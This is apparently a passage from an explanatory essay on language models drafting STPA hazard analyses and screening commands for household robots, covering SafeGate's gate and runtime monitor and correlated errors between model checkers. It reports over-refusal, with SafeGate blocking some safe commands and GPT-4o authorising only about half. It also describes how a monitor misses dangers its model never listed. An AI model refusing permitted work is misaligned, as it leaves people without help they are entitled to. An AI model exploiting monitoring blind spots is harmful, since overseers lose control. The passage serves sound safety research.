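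The quality of the analyses remains unknown, because no practising safety engineers have scored them. For an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions (UCAs) per system and GPT-4o listed 45. The longer lists may contain dangers that the shorter ones miss, or may only divide the same dangers more finely. DeepSeek V3 stopped partway through eight entries, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The log records these interruptions, but a hurried reviewer could take the label to mean that those commands are never unsafe.

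### Decisions that stay with people

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner propose that a language model suggest items at every step of a modified STPA while developers choose among them. For their example, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, they identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. GPT-4o covered all the losses in a few minutes for under $2, then helped merge the hazards into 50, with people deciding how finely to divide them. The researchers designed safeguards for three of the 50. One of these, that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", describes a missing remedy rather than a dangerous state.

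They leave it to developers to judge relevance and severity, set the focus of the analysis and think beyond the model's suggestions. They also warn that easy access to such a tool could lead developers without safety training to do superficial work.

For a home robot, people would have to decide whether losing the ability to dress oneself counts as a loss, and whether the robot may ever move after the user says "stop". A model can set out the arguments, but the manufacturer and the people who live with the robot have to accept the consequences. Someone also has to compare the diagram with the robot, in case the diagram shows a safeguard that nobody has connected, like mcp-loxone's consent module.

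*Integrating STPA with Large Language Models*, an undated essay about a smoke alarm, suggests checking whether each drafted scenario's components exist, whether the system can reach the state described, whether the chain of control is present, and whether the action breaks a safety constraint. The satellite scenario would have failed the first check.

### Fast drafts and slow checks

None of these studies reports how long people took to check the model's work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could yield 80 UCAs and 320 loss scenarios. Reading those 400 items at two minutes each would take more than 13 hours, and finding what the model left out would take longer.

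Checking a model's draft may also make the analyst worse at finding omissions. Siddique (2026) makes this argument in *The Competence Shadow*, using the example of a humanoid robot for elder care. The draft shapes what the analyst thinks of as a hazard. The analyst then spends most of the time verifying its contents, and doubts any of their own ideas that the model did not mention. Managers who see a draft produced in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

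Siddique illustrates this with a hypothetical example in which an analyst working alone would find 85% of the safety issues and the model finds 65%. If the four effects leave the reviewer with 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% of their ability in turn, about 10% of it remains for finding what the model missed. Together they find 65% + (35% × 10% × 85%), or about 68%, which is less than the analyst would find alone. If the analyst works first and then asks the model for gaps, they find an estimated 90%.

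These results follow from assumed values that nobody has measured in safety work. With the same values, Siddique's formula implies that the model would have to find about 84% of the issues (the paper prints 74%) before reviewing its draft worked as well as working alone. A better model could pass that threshold. The effect has some empirical support from a field experiment with 758 consultants, cited by Siddique, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. A robot manufacturer could reasonably have engineers write their own UCAs for the most dangerous skills before they see the model's, though this would give up some of the time saved in drafting.

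### SafeGate's twelve questions about one command

Even a careful design-time analysis will not anticipate everything people ask a robot to do. SafeGate, the screening program in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (April 2026), analyses each request as it arrives. A language model first considers the command alone, then adds the surroundings, and then adds what it knows about the user. At each level it looks for four kinds of hazard, which gives 12 cells. Applied to the tea request, the matrix might look like this:

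| | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hot tea can scald | An arm reaching towards the face may frighten | The robot cannot measure how hot the tea is | A full mug, once put down, can tip over |
| Environment | The cat is on the route | A visitor overhears questions about the user's health | A lamp hides the side table from the camera | The only free surface is above a power strip |
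| User | The user has a weak grip | The user has dementia and may not recognise the robot | The user speaks too softly for the microphone | The user may later drink without checking the temperature |

Five more stages follow:

1. The software matches each hazard to a template that people have written, based on the safety standard for personal care robots. A template states the conditions that would prevent the hazard.
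2. A gate with fixed rules decides what to do. It rejects commands with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. It defers if critical information is missing, if a severe hazard may not be preventable, or if no template fits. Otherwise it authorises the command.
3. For authorised commands, the software combines the templates into a "contract" of conditions that must always hold, conditions for particular actions, and conditions that require a halt.
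4. The planner writes a plan under this contract, and the software steps through it symbolically, tracking such things as where objects are, which are hot and which appliances are on.
5. While the robot works, a monitor checks the contract before and after every action, and halts the robot if it finds a violation.

If no template fits, SafeGate asks the user to create one, so someone who asked the robot for a household task, such as making tea, has to do a safety engineer's job.

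### Six safe commands refused

The researchers tested the matrix, the matching and the gate on a benchmark of 230 written commands. SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe ones, though with a sample that size, the true rate of unsafe authorisations could still be as high as about 3%. It blocked six of the 83 safe commands (7%), deferring four and rejecting two. At that rate, someone who gave a robot ten safe commands a day would get about five needless refusals or questions a week.

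The alternatives authorised either fewer safe commands or more unsafe ones. GPT-4o, asked directly for a verdict, also authorised no unsafe commands, but it authorised only 52% of the safe ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash authorised 12% of the safe ones. SELP and RoboGuard, two existing frameworks that check commands against constraints, authorised 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands, respectively.

Ambiguous commands, such as "Bring it to my chair", are SafeGate's weak point. The right response was to ask for more information, which SafeGate did for 28% of them, compared with 91% for GPT-4o alone. The paper says that SafeGate authorised some of the others because it could resolve them by reasoning, but does not show whether those decisions were safe.

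In a kitchen simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks before the robot moved, so those tasks did not test the monitor that checks for danger during execution. Trials on a physical robot did use the later stages, but the researchers describe the results only in words, with no figures for how often the monitor catches a danger or halts a safe task.

### Timing, feedback and the low-level controller

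SafeGate could catch some of the tea robot's UCAs. If a plan has the robot switch on the kettle and leave the kitchen without switching it off, the symbolic check still records the kettle as on. A template that forbids leaving a heating appliance on would block the plan, even if the plan relied on an automatic switch.

It is much less useful for analysing timing. None of the 12 cells covers actions that come too early, come too late or last too long. The contract can enforce an order of actions, but the symbolic states don't track time, so they cannot show when tea has cooled. The monitor checks before and after each action, so if a cat jumps onto the table while the arm is lowering the mug, the monitor might not detect it until the arm stops. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) notes that a safety check covers only one representation of the world, based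 on the evidence available at one moment.

Language models are slow at continuous monitoring. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) pairs a fast checker that runs five times a second with a slower model that reasons about the scene. In two example traces, the slower model took 4.8 and 3.1 seconds to judge the scene dangerous, while the cat took only four seconds to settle on the table.

SafeGate only partly covers feedback. Its operational category includes sensor limits and misidentified objects, but no stage traces which controller receives which information. It would therefore be unlikely to detect that the tea robot's "failed" message to the planner omits the reason for the failure. It also does not analyse the low-level controller, so it would miss a gripper that opens too early or a protective stop that leaves a mug above the user's lap.

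After a violation, the monitor rejects every further action. This halt would prevent a planner from retrying a dangerous hand-over, but it would also prevent the robot from withdrawing the mug or righting a tilted kettle. An analyst using STPA would treat the halt itself as a control action and identify when it is dangerous.

SafeGate needs a library of templates, and some of the safety constraints that STPA produces could be added to it. For example, the rule that a robot must treat the kettle as on until feedback shows otherwise could become a template. Constraints on motion and timing would have to go into the low-level controller instead.

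### Would the analyst miss what the planner misses?

SafeGate's gate applies fixed rules, but only to hazards that the language model has listed. If the model lists none and identifies no critical gap in its information, the gate authorises the command. A model that fails to identify medicine beside a baby as a hazard could therefore both approve the command and plan it.

There is good evidence that a separate analysis can still help, even when the same model does it. In *Look Before You Jump In*, asking GPT-6 Astra a question before it closed the microwave on the cat would have exposed knowledge that it failed to use when planning. How the model is asked also matters. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o, but they let through 0, 26 and 39 unsafe commands respectively.

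Asking a model separately about hazards does not help if it fails to detect the danger both when directing the robot and when analysing its actions. When Torres-Fonseca and colleagues gave their models only images, eight of the eleven detected more than 90% of the lit burners. But none detected more than 40% of the dangerous objects in microwaves, or more than 30% of the cases where water could damage something, such as a phone in a sink. The models came from three families, so choosing an analyst from a different one would not have removed the weakness.

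Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a different family may help so little. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims put to them, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the planner and the analyst each accept 20% of dangerous commands. If their errors are independent, 4% of dangerous commands get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% do. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

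The study tested 15 open models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. It found a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for mixed pairs. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for mixed pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second way of reading the models, it was slightly higher for mixed pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The claims concerned matters such as which of two numbers is larger, not household hazards, so the exact figures may not apply to robots.

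*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. In a small example from hazard analysis, Claude Sonnet 4 applied STPA to the self-analysing STPA tool and covered 17 of the 21 rules for writing an analysis. Adding the output of three other models, two from OpenAI and one from Google, did not raise the total. This is weak evidence of overlap, because the tool counted coverage by matching keywords.

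Giving a model better information about the scene can improve its hazard analysis more than switching to another model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection rate for dangerous objects in microwaves rose from 29% to 100% when it received a written description of the scene along with the image. The description came from the simulator, and a real robot would need sensors or people to supply the same facts. For example, a plug that measures current would detect whether the kettle was on, even if both models had assumed it was off.
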